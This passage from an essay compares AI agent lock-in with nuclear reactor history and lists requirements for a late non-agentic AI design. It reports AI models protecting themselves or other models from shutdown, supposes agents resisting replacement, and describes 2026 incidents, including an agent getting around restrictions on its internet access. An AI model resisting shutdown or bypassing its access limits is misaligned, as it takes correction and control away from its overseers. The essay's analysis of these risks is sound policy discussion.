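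Utilities and manufacturers defended the light-water reactor, but AI agents might themselves resist being replaced. Bengio cites cases of AI models acting to protect themselves or other models from being shut down. Agents that help write code, test new systems or advise managers could influence which systems replace them. It is uncertain how often agents would resist replacement outside experiments. If they did, this would be a form of lock-in without a nuclear precedent, and it would make switching later harder than switching now.

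The first major AI disaster might leave no time to change course. Nuclear engineers studied Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and improved other reactors afterwards. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* lists autonomous agents acting against their users' interests among AI's "one-way doors", meaning harms that nobody could reverse. If that is right, such a disaster can't prompt the switch to a safer design. Smaller incidents still could, and there were several in 2026.

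These differences make a late switch technically easier for AI than for reactors but much more dangerous to count on. Hatz reports a related conclusion from Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got the project's secrets despite heavy security, so Ord rejects plans to leave safety work until just before somebody builds very powerful AI. Rivals would be close behind, so the leader would have little time for safety.

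### The response to the incidents of 2026

Developers responded to the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and to other unauthorized actions by their agents, mainly with pauses and closer supervision. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

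In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI also promised to accept such evaluators. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

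Governments also focused on supervision. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI incidents.

None of these measures commits a company to a different kind of AI. The pauses came closest, because they interrupted reinforcement learning, but OpenAI restarted its large run within weeks. American regulators and utilities reacted to Three Mile Island in much the same way, by adding safeguards to the existing design. Lindberg observes that nuclear accidents never led governments or utilities to push to move away from light-water reactors.

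No non-agentic system of comparable ability was available to the AI companies, so in this respect they had less choice than reactor developers and could only improve their agents or stop. Pauses of a few weeks were far too short to build a non-agentic alternative, and a longer pause would help only if someone used it to develop one.

### What a late design would need

The cases suggest seven requirements for a non-agentic AI that arrives after agents are established:

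- It should work with existing tools. Android's programmers could add Rust one component at a time, while a molten-salt reactor needed a new fuel industry. Scientist AI is well placed here.
- Buyers need a benefit besides safety. Lithium iron phosphate batteries recovered mainly because they were cheap. LawZero has yet to show that Scientist AI offers one.
- Funding has to continue after the first success. The Integral Fast Reactor lost its money with its fuel cycle still unfinished.
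- Somebody must test it at working scale and keep checking. China's HTR-PM passed tests on commercial-sized cores, whereas the AVR's operators went fourteen years without measuring how hot their fuel got.
- A first market should value what it does well. Gas-cooled reactors now have customers who want very hot steam. For a Predictor, these might be scientists, or companies that need an independent check on their agents.
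- Rules may have to bind all competitors if the safer design costs more. White phosphorus matches disappeared through bans, taxes and the Berne Convention. Bengio wants a coalition of countries to agree on safe development, but inspectors would find software much harder to check than matches or uranium. Some of the writers Hatz reviews would therefore monitor advanced chips instead.
- The design has to be ready before the moment of decision. Small gas-cooled modules came after utilities had chosen light water, and PIUS was still on paper when Chernobyl made people look for alternatives. A tested non-agentic AI would make it cheaper for companies to stop using a dangerous agent, since they would have something else to sell.
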